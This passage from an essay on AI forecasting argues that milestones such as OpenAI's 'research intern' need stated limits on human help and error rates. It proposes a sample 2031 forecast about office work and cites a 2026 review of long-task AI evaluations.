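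OpenAI's definition of its research intern has a similar problem, because it permits human direction without saying how much and sets no success rate. The intern is supposed to handle some tasks that take days, but in the November figures that Udinmwen reported, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks. Outsiders can't tell whether the intern has to succeed at most of the longer tasks or only a few.

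A forecaster could avoid these problems by stating how much human time the milestone allows and how many errors may remain. For the imagined economy, the wording might be:

> By the end of 2031, people in ten named office occupations spend, on average, at most 10 percent as long on each piece of work as people did in 2024, because AI does the rest. Their time includes instructing the AI, checking and correcting its work, and redoing failures. People may check as many of the results as they like. Independent experts find serious errors in at most 2 percent of a random sample of 1,000 finished pieces.

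The time limit includes all human help, so a company can't meet it by moving the work from writing to reviewing. The error limit prevents a company from meeting the time limit by approving everything without reading it. The forecaster would still need to list the occupations, define a serious error and find reliable figures for 2024.

A second forecast could keep the same limits but add that nobody examines individual results before use. Any economy that met the second forecast would also meet the first, so the first must be at least as likely. A forecaster who gave the first a 60 percent chance and the second 25 percent would be implying a 35 percent chance that AI does nine tenths of this work by 2031 but people still check at least some of it before use. A forecast about AGI alone would not show that possibility.

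Checking whether an AI had met the 10 percent limit would also require a record of how much people helped. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reviewed tests of AI on long, realistic tasks and found that almost every one lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, and results that covered both cost and capability.
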